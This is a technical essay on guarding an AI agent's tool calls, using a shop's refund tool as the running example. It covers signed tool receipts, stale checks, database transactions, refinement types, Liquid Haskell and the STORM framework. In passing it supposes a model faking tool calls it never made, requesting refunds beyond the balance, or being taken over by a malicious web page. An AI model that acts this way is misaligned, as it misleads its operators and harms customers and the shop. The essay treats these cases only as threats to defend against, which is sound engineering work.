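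When the tools run on different servers, a signature can replace the shared storage. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes agent software that signs a receipt for every tool call, covering the tool's name, inputs, output and time. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never took place. Because the signature covers the inputs, a refund tool that compares them with its own won't accept a receipt for a check of C1 in place of one for C2. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly says that when a server sends out state and later gets it back, the server must treat that state as if an attacker had written it, and must protect its integrity whenever it affects authorization or business logic. A signed receipt stays valid after it is used, so the host needs a list of used receipts, whereas it can delete a stored witness after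 the refund.

### When the witness goes stale

Suppose `check_duplicate` succeeds at 10:00 and the model asks the customer to confirm. At 10:01 a human colleague sees the complaint and refunds C2. At 10:02 the customer says yes, and the model calls `issue_refund` with a valid handle. The witness has the right type and concerns the right charge, but C2 has nothing left to refund.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between reading a value and acting on it. They labeled the tasks by hand for possible errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents make them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on the problem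 in agents.

Lilienthal and Hong's most effective countermeasure fused two tools into one, so that the model didn't have to run between the check and the use. In their test, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A collision is much less likely in that time, but another process can still act. An expiry time has the same weakness on a larger scale, since a witness that lasts five minutes can be wrong for nearly all of that time if the state changes just after the check.

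To close the gap, the host must check again in the same database transaction that records the refund. A transaction is a group of database operations that succeed or fail together, and the database can stop other processes from changing the same rows until it ends. For the balance alone, a single statement is enough:

```sql
UPDATE charges
SET refunded = refunded + 4999
WHERE id = 'C2' AND refunded + 4999 <= amount;
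```

If the colleague has already refunded C2, the statement changes no rows, and the host sends no money. The same statement stops the second of two simultaneous calls.

It is not enough for the duplicate, however. If the colleague has refunded C1 instead, C2 still has 4,999 cents available, so the update succeeds and the customer gets the order for free. C2 is a duplicate only while C1 stands, so the transaction has to lock both charges and confirm that C1 is still in force before it refunds C2. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) records a version number with each stored item that a handle refers to. A refund host could do the repeated check quickly by comparing the current version numbers of C1 and C2 with those in the witness.

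This takes away part of what the types promised. King and Noonan want a program to check once and then drop the error branch. That works for their lists and tables because those values never change. When a Haskell program adds an entry to one of Noonan's tables, it gets a new table with a new name, and a proof about the old table remains true of the old table. A payment database changes in place, and no type changes with it. `issueRefund` must therefore be able to fail even when it receives a perfectly good witness:

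```ts
issueRefund(duplicate: DuplicateCharge): Promise<RefundId | NoLongerRefundable>
```

The compiler still guarantees that every refund follows a successful duplicate check on the same charge, but not that the result of the check still holds. An earlier check is enough for facts that don't change, such as which order a payment was for. The balance and the status of C1 can change, so they need the second check.

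A host could recover the stronger guarantee inside the transaction by giving each transaction a type-level name and requiring proofs to carry that name. Code that used a proof from an earlier transaction in a later one would then not compile. Haskell uses the same technique to keep temporary memory from escaping the computation that owns it, and Noonan credits it as the source of the naming technique. But the model can't take part in such a transaction, because the database would have to keep the rows locked while the model wrote its next call or the customer thought about an answer.

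If the host has to repeat a check as quick as comparing two rows, the earlier witness adds little, and a single tool that checks and refunds in one transaction would be the better design. Witnesses are useful when the host can't repeat the check on the spot, for instance because a person reviewed the case or an outside bank took an hour to reply. The host then relies on the witness for that step and rechecks only what may have changed.

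### The check behind the witness

Even a fresh witness can be wrong if the function that creates it has a bug. Suppose `checkDuplicate` compares the customer and the amount but not the order. If a customer deliberately buys the same 4,999-cent item twice, the function mistakenly returns a `DuplicateCharge`, and everything after it compiles and runs as designed. The compiler does not check whether `checkDuplicate` correctly tests for duplicates.

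Noonan acknowledges that a library's author can use a function called `axiom` to declare any statement true, and the compiler will accept it without proof. Haskell's type system is also inconsistent as a logic, so a program can "prove" anything, for example with an expression that never finishes running. Noonan suggests keeping the assumptions in one small module for careful review and deriving everything else from them.

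The guarantee also depends on the database being accurate. If a colleague issues the refund on the payment company's website, the shop's own records may not show it until the company sends an update. In that case, a transaction on those records will find 4,999 cents still available and approve a second refund. The payment company's own limit might stop it, but the host's types will not. Ma and Schmid explicitly state similar assumptions for their system, whose guarantees require trust in the component that issues handles, the data store, the policy engine and the program that executes actions.

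As with brands, the developer has fewer places to review, just the module that creates `DuplicateCharge` values and any casts. The reviewer still has to decide whether the check is right, and the compiler can't help while the condition exists only in a function body. A programmer can write a condition such as "the amount is at most the remaining balance" into the type itself.

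## Refinement types: attaching logical conditions to arguments

A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached. Jhala and Vazou (2020), in *Refinement Types*, write the non-negative integers as `int{v: 0 ≤ v}`, meaning every integer `v` for which `0 ≤ v`. The condition on one argument can mention another. In one of their examples, the function `get` takes an array `x` and an index that must be at least 0 and less than `length(x)`, so a program that might read past the end of an array doesn't compile. A refund limit is the same kind of condition, requiring that the amount refunded not exceed the refundable amount of the charge.

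Ada had a form of refinement types, such as a type for a range of integers, before Freeman and Pfenning introduced the term in 1991 for something narrower. Clancy explains in *Refinement Types, Annotated Bibliography* that their system let programmers in ML, a functional language, split a data type into smaller subsets. The compiler could then recognize that a function covered every case it would receive, even if it didn't cover every case of the full type. Most later systems instead attach formulas about numbers and other data, and rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make such a formula true.

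### Subtyping by implication

A type checker often has to decide whether a value of one type may go where the program requires another. For refinement types, `int{v: p}` is a subtype of `int{v: q}` if `p` implies `q` in the current context. The context consists of facts the checker has collected up to that point in the program, such as conditions on other variables.

*Mechanizing Refinement Types* (Borkowski, Vazou and Jhala, 2022) gives the example of a program that passes a positive integer to a function requiring an integer of at least 0. The checker accepts the call because `0 < v` implies `0 ≤ v`, and the programmer doesn't have to write a conversion. The reverse implication fails at `v = 0`. To test whether `p` implies `q`, the checker uses the solver to search for a counterexample, meaning values that make `p` true and `q` false. If there is none, the implication holds.

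The rule reverses for function inputs, so a function that accepts more can replace one that accepts less, but not the other way round. Each function that a host registers as a tool has to accept any arguments that pass the schema, which for a refund means any amount of 1 cent or more. Directly registering a function that accepts only amounts up to the refundable balance therefore causes a compile-time error. The developer has to wrap it in another function that also handles larger amounts.

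### The refund limit as a formula

Condition 3 requires that the amount not exceed what remains refundable. Let `captured(c)` be the number of cents the shop collected on charge `c`, and `refunded(c)` the number it has already paid back. TypeScript has no refinement types, so this code uses an invented notation for them:

```ts
issueRefund(
  c: Charge,
  amount: { v: int | 0 < v && v <= captured(c) - refunded(c) }
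): Promise<RefundId>
```

Suppose the host passes the model's amount straight to this function:

```ts
async function handleRefund(c: Charge, amount: { v: int | 1 <= v }) {
  return issueRefund(c, amount); // compile-time error
}
```

Because the schema has already rejected zero and negative numbers, the checker knows that the amount is at least 1, but it knows nothing else about it. For the call to compile, this implication would have to hold for every amount and every charge (`∧` means "and", `⇒` means "implies" and `¬` means "not"):

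```text
1 ≤ amount  ⇒  0 < amount ∧ amount ≤ captured(c) − refunded(c)
```

The checker sends the solver the negation of the implication and asks for values that make it true:

```text
1 ≤ amount ∧ ¬(0 < amount ∧ amount ≤ captured(c) − refunded(c))
```

An amount of 5,000, with 4,999 captured and 0 refunded, is a counterexample, so the implication is false and the handler doesn't compile. The solver treats the captured and refunded sums as unknown integers, so it might instead return an impossible counterexample, such as a charge with a negative captured sum. A developer can exclude such cases by stating that `0 ≤ refunded(c) ≤ captured(c)`, but the counterexample with 5,000 remains.

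The handler compiles once it tests the amount:

```ts
const paid = await readCaptured(c); // { v: int | v == captured(c) }
const back = await readRefunded(c); // { v: int | v == refunded(c) }

if (amount <= paid - back) {
  return issueRefund(c, amount);    // accepted
}
return error("The amount exceeds what remains refundable.");
```

Inside the `if`, the test is one of the facts in the context. Jhala and Vazou call this path-sensitive reasoning, because the facts depend on which branch the program has taken. The solver now receives a longer formula:

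```text
1 ≤ amount ∧ paid = captured(c) ∧ back = refunded(c) ∧ amount ≤ paid − back
  ∧ ¬(0 < amount ∧ amount ≤ captured(c) − refunded(c))
```

No values satisfy the formula. Replacing `paid` and `back` with what they equal turns the test into `amount ≤ captured(c) − refunded(c)`. Everything inside the brackets is then true, which makes the last part of the formula false.

The checker also rejects a test that is too weak. If the developer forgets earlier refunds and writes `if (amount <= paid)`, the solver can produce a counterexample like C1 after the goodwill gesture, with 4,999 captured, 2,000 refunded and a request for 4,999. A smart constructor containing the same mistake would compile. *Liquid Types*, by Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala, reports a real case in which their checker pinpointed an error in an open-source bit-vector library, in a function whose safety check was insufficient.

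This checking happens once, before the host handles any complaint, so the checker has no access to the amounts that models will later request. It ensures that the host contains an adequate test, which then runs on every call using the numbers in the payment records. When a model writes `issue_refund("C2", 49990)`, the `if` stops the refund.

At that point the host knows every number, so it needs only arithmetic, not a solver. Similarly, *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against procedural rules, evaluates the conditions directly when checking a proposed call and uses an SMT encoding when it must search for arguments that would satisfy them.

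### A balance that changes

The solver doesn't know what `refunded` means. It treats the name as an uninterpreted function, about which it knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. For a given charge, `refunded(c)` is therefore one fixed number, even though the real balance changes with every refund. As a result, the checker would accept this code:

```ts
if (amount <= paid - back) {
  await issueRefund(c, amount);
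  await issueRefund(c, amount); // also accepted
}
```

A developer can repair this by adding the state of the records to the formula. Let `refunded(s, c)` be the sum refunded in state `s`, and let `issueRefund` return a new state `t` in which `refunded(t, c) = refunded(s, c) + amount`. The second refund then requires `amount ≤ captured(c) − refunded(s, c) − amount`. For a refund of 4,999 on a charge of 4,999 with no earlier refunds, this condition is false, so the code no longer compiles.

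The repair covers only changes made by code the checker examines. A colleague can still issue a refund between the test and the payment, so the host still needs the SQL statement that checks and updates the balance in one step. A shop that already has that statement gains little from a refinement type for condition 3, because the database would reject the excessive refund anyway. The type is more useful when the payment service doesn't enforce the limit, or when the amount passes through a lot of host code between the test and the refund.

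### How liquid types keep checking automatic

If the amount passes through six functions on its way to the refund, each function might need its own refinement type. Writing these by hand is tedious. In DML, an earlier system, annotations made up about 31% of the text of the benchmark programs.

Liquid types, which Rondon et al. introduced in 2008, let the computer infer most of these conditions. The name is short for "Logically Qualified Data Types". The programmer supplies a list of qualifiers, which are small conditions such as `0 < v` or `v ≤ ?`, where `?` can stand for any variable in the program. Every inferred condition is a set of these qualifiers joined by "and". Since a program has finitely many variables, there are finitely many combinations, and the algorithm looks for the strongest one that fits the code.

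Two other restrictions keep the problem decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always finish with a yes or a no. A program must first pass ML's ordinary type checker, and liquid types only add conditions to the types that checker infers. The system also translates every implication into a decidable logic with equality, uninterpreted functions and linear arithmetic (addition, subtraction, and multiplication by constants).

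On a set of programs that access arrays, this reduced the annotations needed to prove the accesses safe from 31% of the program text to under 1%. Array bounds are a favorable case because a fixed list of qualifiers covers most of them. For the few programs where the list was insufficient, the programmer typically had to add one or two qualifiers.

The restrictions also mean that the checker rejects some safe programs. Suppose the host caps a request at the refundable balance with `issueRefund(c, min(amount, paid - back))`. With the qualifier `v ≤ ?`, the system can infer that the result of `min` is no larger than either argument, which proves the upper limit. The checker still correctly rejects the call, because the result is 0 when nothing remains to refund, and 0 is not an allowed amount.

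If the developer adds a test that something remains, the code is safe, but the checker may still reject it. Other parts of the program might call `min` with negative numbers, and its inferred type has to cover those calls too, so the type doesn't guarantee a positive result. The developer can add a qualifier stating that the result equals one of the two arguments, which is enough to prove that this refund is positive. When the checker rejects a program because the subtyping rule is too cautious, Rondon and colleagues suggest inserting a few run-time checks.

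### Which conditions fit the logic

How well a solver copes with a condition depends on the operations in its formula and on where its facts come from.

| Condition | Formula | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is positive | `0 < v` | Arithmetic alone |
| The shop keeps a 15% fee | `100·v ≤ 85·captured(c)` | Arithmetic and a trusted read of the records |
| The charge belongs to the customer | `owner(c) = customer` | Equality and a trusted lookup |
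| The charge is for this order | `c ∈ charges(o)` | Sets and a trusted lookup |
| The notice is polite | `polite(m)` | A judgment that no formula defines |

Solvers handle linear arithmetic and equality well, and Jhala and Vazou note that a checker can add other decidable theories, such as those of sets, strings and bit vectors. The fee in the table is linear because 85% is a constant. Converting a refund into another currency is harder to check because it multiplies the amount by an exchange rate that the host reads at run time. Rondon's system treats multiplication of two unknowns as an uninterpreted function, so the solver can't prove even that doubling the amount doubles the result. The checker may therefore reject correct code.

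Jhala and Vazou also exclude quantifiers from the conditions, so a type can't express the requirement that every item in an order has come back to the warehouse. Solvers accept such formulas, and the verification languages Dafny and F\* use them, but the outcome can depend on the solver's heuristics. Without quantifiers, a developer whose program fails to compile doesn't have to wonder whether those heuristics caused the failure.

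#### Facts the checker accepts without proof

Condition 4 is a simple equation, `owner(c) = customer`, but the solver has no data on who owns which charge. That information comes from a database lookup, and the developer has to declare that the lookup returns `owner(c)`. The checker accepts this declaration without proof, which makes it a trusted assumption. If the query reads the wrong column, the host will still compile and will refund other customers' payments.

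Some of what a smart constructor leaves to a reviewer can move out of the trusted part. The developer can define a duplicate in the logic:

```text
duplicates(c, d)  =  c ≠ d ∧ order(c) = order(d) ∧ captured(c) = captured(d)
```

If `checkDuplicate` compares only the customer and the amount, the solver will find two charges for different orders that pass the comparison, and the function won't compile. But the checker can't verify that the definition of a duplicate is right. A customer who pays for one order in two equal installments creates two charges that satisfy the definition, and neither is a duplicate.

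The checker's guarantee also assumes that integers have no upper limit, but a computer's integers often do. Suppose the host's language has 32-bit integers that wrap around, and the developer writes the refund test as `amount + back <= paid`. In ordinary arithmetic this is the same test as before, so the checker accepts it. But if a model calls the tool with an amount of 2,147,483,647 cents, the largest 32-bit integer, on a charge with 2,000 already refunded, the sum wraps around to −2,147,481,649, and the request for more than 21 million dollars passes the test. Jhala and Vazou point out that a stricter type for addition can rule out overflow, but someone has to choose to use that type.

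The checker may also be wrong. Borkowski and colleagues explain that naively combining refinement types with generic types can make a checker lose a condition and accept bad programs. They designed a core language that avoids this and proved it sound in 9,400 lines of Liquid Haskell, a refinement type checker for Haskell. The proof covers that core language and assumes that the solver checks implications correctly.

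#### Conditions outside the logic

Some conditions, such as politeness, cannot be defined by a formula about numbers and sets. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes basic conditions for agents that range from arithmetic to natural-language phrases such as "busy intersection" or "rotten food", which a fallible model may have to judge.

A developer could still write `polite(m)` in a type. The host would ask a second model whether the message is polite, and the developer would declare that the model's answer is always correct. The checker would then ensure that no notice goes out unless the model has judged the message polite, but that judgment could be wrong.

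An inconsistent judge causes a worse problem. An uninterpreted function must return the same output for the same input, but a model may classify a message as polite once and rude the next time. If the host calls the judge twice on the same message and has a branch for when the answers differ, the context in that branch contains both `polite(m)` and `¬polite(m)`. A contradiction implies everything, so the checker will accept any code there, including a refund without a test, and the host will run that code whenever the two answers differ. It is safer to declare only that the function returns the judge's verdict on that particular call, which is true but weaker than what the developer wanted.

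Some precise conditions concern the order of events more than values. Barke and Murali match preconditions on a tool's inputs with first-order logic, the family to which refinement formulas belong. They suggest temporal logic, which describes sequences of events, for a rule that the agent must authenticate a customer before retrieving that customer's order.

### Two proposals for agents

Two papers from 2026 apply the term "refinement type" to agents, and both end up with a check at run time.

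*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) describes agents in a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language whose programs consist of functions. The calculus has separate constructs for model calls, tool calls, loops and memory. A refinement type `{x : τ | P(x)}` comes from a construct called `guard`, which tests the condition `P` on a result and stops with an error if it is false. Liu notes that `guard` is shorthand for an `if`. According to the main safety theorem, a well-typed agent either produces a value of the expected type or stops at a failed guard.

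The theory covers only agents whose model runs at temperature 0, where Liu assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Liu argues that this fits most agents in production, because 72% of the surveyed configurations that set a temperature use 0.3 or less. But a model at 0.3 still samples its output, so the same prompt can lead to different tool calls. This probably matters little for guards, which test whatever output arrives, but it matters more for Liu's claims that two differently written agents are equivalent. The proofs also assume that every model and tool call returns a result, though Liu acknowledges that real calls can time out.

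Liu checked the core theory in the proof assistant Coq, with 42 theorems in 1,519 lines. A tool based on the calculus examined 835 agent configurations from GitHub and reported errors in 94.1% of them, mostly missing fields. That figure is a poor measure of actual bugs, because 23 of the 50 reported errors that Liu inspected by hand were false alarms in which code outside the configuration file supplied the missing field. All 133 execution tests with a real model passed, including one in which a guard required an answer of exactly three words, but none of these tests put a refinement on a tool's arguments.

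Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, does apply a refinement to tool calls. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts for an agent, and its manifest lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making payments. Every tool call, which Metere calls an envelope, must pass through a function whose input has this type:

```text
{ e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ M.caps }
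```

The function accepts a call only if its capability appears in the manifest `M`. A skill that declares only web search can't make a payment, even if a malicious page has taken control of the model.

This condition doesn't mention the arguments. If a refund skill declares the capability to pay, a refund of 49,990 cents on C2 satisfies the condition, and so does a refund of the stranger's charge C9. To enforce conditions 3 and 4, the type would have to refer to the charge, the amount and the payment records, as the type of `issueRefund` does.

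Metere describes a call outside the manifest as a compile-time error and suggests Liquid Haskell or F\* for a full implementation. The published version is a JavaScript function that throws a `RefinementError` when such a call arrives, and it uses neither an SMT solver nor a refinement type checker. Metere also advises developers to keep either the type-level check or the run-time one, arguing that having both is redundant. This advice is wrong for calls written by a model, because a call's capability is known only when the call arrives. A refinement type checker would therefore reject the host if the run-time test were deleted, just as it would reject the refund handler without its test.

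Metere reports 53 passing unit tests for the whole package, which includes the refinement check, and supplies a demonstration skill. The tests confirm that the function throws an error for undeclared capabilities, but they don't measure how many of an agent's wrong calls it would stop.

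## What Liquid Haskell has shown in practice

Metere suggests Liquid Haskell, a plugin for the Haskell compiler GHC, for a full implementation of the capability check. Developers write refinement types in special comments beside their code, and the plugin turns them into formulas for an SMT solver. Researchers have long used Liquid Haskell on ordinary programs, including existing libraries, web applications and parts of compilers, and have also studied why few developers adopt it.

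### Ten thousand lines of library code

In *From Safety To Termination And Back* (2014), Vazou, Seidel and Jhala ran Liquid Haskell on 39 modules of existing Haskell libraries, totalling 10,204 lines of code. For list functions, they proved facts about length, such as that applying a function to every element doesn't change the list's length. For sets and maps stored as trees, they proved that every public function finishes and returns a correctly ordered tree. For array sorting, byte strings and text, they proved that the code stays within the memory it is allowed to read and write.

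The specifications were 1,652 lines long, about one line for every six lines of code, and hints for the checker added another 4.5%. Checking everything took 37 minutes. The slowest module, which has 673 lines, took more than five minutes.

Liquid Haskell exposed a bug in the standard Haskell library for Unicode text. The library stored text in 16-bit units, with each character taking one or two. Its `mapAccumL` function applies a caller-supplied function to each character and stores the results in an array. The loop checked that there was room for the original character, then wrote the new one. If the caller's function turned a one-unit letter into a two-unit emoji when only one unit was left, the library would write past the end of the array. Liquid Haskell rejected the code because the type of the writing function requires room for the character it receives, and the fix was to measure the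 new character instead of the original.

A refund handler can contain the same mistake. Suppose it checks the requested amount against the balance, then adds return postage and refunds the total. The refinement on `issueRefund` applies to the total passed to the function, so the earlier check doesn't satisfy it and the handler fails to compile.

Vazou and colleagues also found that Liquid Haskell itself was unsound, meaning that it could accept programs that violate their types. Haskell is lazy, so it computes a value only when the program needs it. In their example, a function is declared to return a result that is at least 0 and less than its input. Given 0, it can't return such a result and runs forever. The checker nevertheless assumes that a result `b` exists with `0 ≤ b` and `b < 0`, and from this contradiction it can prove that a later division by zero is safe. In most languages the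 program would hang before reaching the division, but Haskell never computes the unused result, so the program reaches the division and crashes.

The fix was to rely on a function's refinements only after proving that the function finishes. The checker proved this without help for 67% of the recursive functions. Another 30% needed a hint or an extra parameter, and Vazou and colleagues marked the remaining 3% as possibly never finishing. TypeScript and Rust compute a function's arguments before calling it, so a host written in either language would avoid this particular problem.

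### Access policies in web applications

The closest precedent for a tool interface is STORM, a web framework that Lehmann, Kunkel and colleagues presented in 2021. In a web application, a server function called a handler reads or changes a database in response to a browser's request. The handler can't trust that request, just as a tool's host can't trust a call from the model.

A STORM developer puts the database tables and their access policies in one file. A policy is a condition on a row and a user. In a wish list application, for example, only the owner may add a wish, and other people may read its description only if the wish is public. A handler that shows someone's entire wish list to any visitor doesn't compile until the developer restricts the query to public wishes when the visitor isn't the owner.

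To check this, STORM gives every operation a type with two sets of users. `auth` contains users who may see everything the operation has read, and `obs` contains users to whom it sends data. When one operation follows another, the types combine like this:

```text
first  : ⟨auth₁, obs₁⟩
second : ⟨auth₂, obs₂⟩

first; second  compiles only if  obs₂ ⊆ auth₁
first; second : ⟨auth₁ ∩ auth₂, obs₁ ∪ obs₂⟩
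```

The condition `obs₂ ⊆ auth₁` requires everyone who receives data from the second operation to have permission to see the data the first one read. The combined operation keeps only the users who may see both sets of data (`∩`) and records everyone who receives data from either operation (`∪`).

The rule also catches indirect leaks. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, a page lists users who have a wish above some price. It displays only names, which are public, but it doesn't compile because the list depends on private prices. A refund tool can leak in a similar way. If the model requests a refund of 5,000 cents on the stranger's charge C9 and the host replies that the amount exceeds what remains refundable, the reply reveals that C9 exists and has less than 5,000 cents left to refund.

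#### Evidence from another table

Many policies depend on a row in a different table. In the wish list application, some wishes are visible only to the owner's followers, and a separate table records who follows whom. Stating directly that such a row exists would require a quantifier, which would make automatic checking unreliable. STORM instead lets the developer declare a relation and state that every row of a table establishes it. Once the handler has fetched a row, the checker can use it as proof that the relation holds.

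A policy for refunds could look like this, in a slightly simplified version of STORM's notation:

```text
Charge
  customer UserId
  cents    Int
  assert @Owned

Refund
  charge   ChargeId
  cents    Int
  insert @OwnCharge

declare owns : UserId → ChargeId → Bool

def Owned(row: Charge):                  owns(row.customer, row.id)
def OwnCharge(row: Refund, user: User):  owns(user.id, row.charge)
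```

Each row in the charge table establishes that its customer owns that charge, and a user may add a refund only for a charge the user owns. A handler that takes `charge_id` from a tool call and immediately records a refund doesn't compile. To compile, it must first find a charge with that ID belonging to the logged-in customer, whose identity comes from the session. This enforces condition 4 throughout the host, including in handlers added later.

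A STORM policy can't depend on the absence of a row, so it can't directly express "nobody has refunded this charge yet." The same limit prevented Lehmann and colleagues from directly porting a conference system's policy that let reviewers see a paper only if they weren't listed in a table of conflicts. Policies can't group rows either, so the shop couldn't write one that adds up earlier refunds. It would have to keep a running total in each charge's row.

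Once a handler has fetched evidence for a relation, STORM treats the relation as true until that handler finishes, even if the database changes. The next handler starts with no evidence and has to query again. If each tool call runs in its own handler, `issue_refund` can't rely on stale evidence of a duplicate from `check_duplicate`. The host still needs the SQL balance check to catch changes made while the handler is running.

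#### Cost and trusted code

Lehmann and colleagues ported policies from applications built with four earlier systems, and reported only one, the conference policy, that they could not express directly. They then wrote three applications in full and built two new ones for real users. Voltron is a shared code editor for classes of about 50 and 100 students, and Disco is a video chat service for academic workshops.

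| Application | Lines of server code | Lines of policy | Lines of type annotations | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference manager | 644 | 57 | 43 | 79 |
| Course manager | 198 | 19 | 5 | 20 |
| Wish list | 334 | 21 | 20 | 27 |
| Voltron | 756 | 37 | 29 | 44 |
| Disco | 859 | 32 | 43 | 120 |

The annotations are a modest burden. A mistake in an annotation causes a compile-time error, but a mistake in a policy does not, so people have to review the policies. Lehmann and colleagues report that policies make up less than 1% of the code in Voltron and Disco, but that total includes more than 5,600 lines of browser code. Policies are about 4% of the server code, which is still little enough to read in one sitting.

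The framework must also be correct. Lehmann and colleagues proved the security of a simplified version in which every table has exactly two columns. The full framework relies on ordinary database libraries that the proof doesn't cover.

A type error exposed a leak in Disco that its developers think they would otherwise have missed. Disco lets users hide which room they are in, and it lets the people in a room change its topic. Enforcing the rule about topics could reveal a hidden user's location. Voltron's developers added policies after writing the application. Adding them took less than two days and required only minor changes to the code.

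A refund host could get similar benefits for ownership and privacy. But the policy above permits a refund of either C1 or C2, because both belong to the customer. STORM also couldn't track data through the model. Once the host shows the model a customer's address, the model can copy it into any later call, and no type records where the text came from. To be safe, the host would have to treat all of the model's output as if it contained everything the model had read in that conversation.

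### Name capture in a compiler

*Refinement-Types Driven Development* (Domínguez and Spiwack, 2025) applies Liquid Haskell to a common source of compiler bugs, the handling of variable names. In the paper's notation, `λx.y` is a function that takes an input `x` and returns `y`, a variable defined outside the function. Suppose a compiler has to replace `y` with another outside variable, also called `x`. Simple replacement gives `λx.x`, a function that returns its own input, because the inner `x` has captured the outer one. The compiler should first rename the input to `z`, so that the replacement produces `λz.x`.

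GHC avoids capture by keeping a set of the names in use, the scope, and renaming any input whose name is already in it. Programmers can still forget a step. An earlier Haskell library called the foil makes the type checker enforce the procedure, but it needs a type-level name for every scope, special constraints to record how one scope extends another, and explicit conversions between them. With refinement types, most of that machinery becomes a statement about sets:

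```haskell
type ScopedExp S = {e:Exp | isSubsetOf (freeVars e) S}

substitute
  :: scope:Set Int                  -- the names in use
  -> s:Subst (ScopedExp scope)      -- what to replace each variable with
  -> ScopedExp (domain s)           -- the expression to change
  -> ScopedExp scope                -- the result
```

The free variables of an expression are those defined outside it. The type requires that every free variable of the result belong to the scope. Domínguez and Spiwack didn't have to change the code of `substitute` to make it pass.

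Domínguez and Spiwack then deliberately removed the renaming step, and Liquid Haskell still accepted the program. The wrong result `λx.x` has no free variables, so it satisfies the type in any scope. The missing rule is that the program must never add a name that is already in scope. A formula about sets doesn't capture this, because adding `x` to a set that contains `x` gives the same set. They call the rule "a kind of temporal invariant", since it concerns what the program did before adding the name.

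They fixed this by using an abstract type, as smart constructors do. Other code can no longer modify a scope directly and must call `withRefreshed`, which checks the name, picks a new one if necessary and then extends the scope. A refinement on `withRefreshed` gives the solver the facts that the resulting name was absent from the old scope and is present in the new one.

A stricter refinement that specified exactly which free variables the result must have could also have rejected this bug, because the correct result `λz.x` has the free variable `x` and `λx.x` has none. But somebody would have to think of that condition and the checker would have to prove it, whereas the abstract type needed only one carefully written function.

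The same division of work suits the refund tool:

```ts
issueRefund(
  d: DuplicateCharge,
  amount: { v: int | 0 < v && v <= remaining(d) }
): Promise<RefundId | NoLongerRefundable>
```

`DuplicateCharge` again shows that the host ran the duplicate check. The refinement checks the arithmetic for any partial amount, so each way of calculating one doesn't need its own constructor. A refinement on the amount alone would allow a refund of a charge nobody had investigated.

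Domínguez and Spiwack also applied Liquid Haskell to a larger program that solves equations of the kind that arise in type checking. They did much of this work with Liquid Haskell as it stood, then extended it to reason about lookup tables so that the solver it uses could prove more without help. Because of a bug in the tool, they assumed an important function signature instead of checking it. They encountered 18 bugs in the tool over the whole study. Checking the larger program took three minutes. Queries to the solver took only 11 seconds of this, so most of the delay came from Liquid Haskell itself.

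AI code completion largely wrote one of the proofs. This is a good use of a language model because the checker rejects a wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the model. But a wrong assumption or policy would still compile.

Domínguez and Spiwack recommend refinement types for everyday programming in the future, but they conclude that "the tooling is not ready for widespread use."

### Why few developers use it

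*Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 developers. Twelve knew Haskell but were new to Liquid Haskell. They followed a short tutorial and then built a queue while thinking aloud. The other seven had used Liquid Haskell, mostly in academic research. They gave interviews and walked the researchers through a project. The study identified nine usability barriers in three categories.

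| Group | Barrier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unclear divide between Haskell and Liquid Haskell | Twelve participants said they had to write Haskell differently to suit the checker |
| | Confusing verification features | New users couldn't tell which functions a refinement may contain |
| | Unfamiliarity with proof engineering | One participant specified that removing an item makes a queue shorter, but not by exactly one |
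| Developer experience | Unhelpful error messages | An experienced user complained of messages like "5 is not less than 4" |
| | Limited editor support | Refinements look like ordinary comments, without highlighting |
| | Too few learning resources | Experienced users turned to the tool's creators for answers |
| | Complex installation | A faculty member with a PhD in theorem proving failed to install it |
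| Scalability | Limits of automation | The tool gives no hint that a property needs a proof by hand |
| | Slow checks and solver limits | One user's complete proof took about five hours |

The study doesn't show how common each barrier is. Its tutorial used an older version of the tool. Some experienced users had stopped using the tool for unrelated reasons, such as moving to a language without refinement types or to a project that didn't need proofs.

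Checks that pass for the wrong reason are probably the greatest danger for a tool interface. One experienced user added a definition that contradicted another assumption, which made every property in the program pass. A new user pointed out that a successful check may only mean the specification is too permissive. A team can guard against both problems by testing the specification as well as the code. The build should fail if a developer deletes the balance test from the refund handler or weakens it to `amount <= paid`.

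Some evidence suggests that developers can benefit from refinement types despite these barriers. In *User-driven Design and Evaluation of Liquid Types in Java*, Gamboa, Santos and colleagues (2021) surveyed developers to choose the syntax of LiquidJava, an extension of Java. They then tested it with 30 Java developers and concluded that it helped users find more bugs and debug faster, and that users intended to adopt it. In an example from *LiquidJava* (Gamboa, Fonseca and Aldrich, 2022), the checker rejects a program that reads a file after closing it.

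The 30 developers were also new to refinement types, so a syntax designed around their preferences may explain part of the better result. But they too complained about unclear error messages and difficult installation. An intention to use a tool is weaker evidence than actual use, and the tool's designers ran the study.

Liquid Haskell has improved since some of these complaints arose. *A hundred pull requests for Liquid Haskell* (Domínguez, 2025) describes a March 2025 release with better support for proofs, closer integration with GHC and a large overhaul of how the tool resolves names. *Qualified Imports and Alias Resolution in Liquid Haskell* (Góngora, 2025), published that September, reports further work on how the tool handles names, one of the things that had confused new users. Neither post measures whether developers now find the tool easier to use.

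### Where to use it in a tool interface

The Liquid Haskell studies, like those of TypeScript, concern source code that a compiler can inspect. In a tool interface, that code is the host's handlers and the functions they call. None of these studies estimates how many of a model's wrong calls a refinement type would stop.

Within the host, the evidence supports starting small. One participant in the study by Gamboa and colleagues had seen coworkers use Liquid Haskell only for simple conditions on a function's inputs and outputs, and the researchers see this lighter use as an opportunity. Domínguez and Spiwack advise starting with the functions where refinements bring the most benefit for the least effort, since code with refinements works alongside code without them. For the shop, that would be `issueRefund` and the few functions that calculate the refund amount. A tool that only looks up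 opening hours doesn't need refinements.

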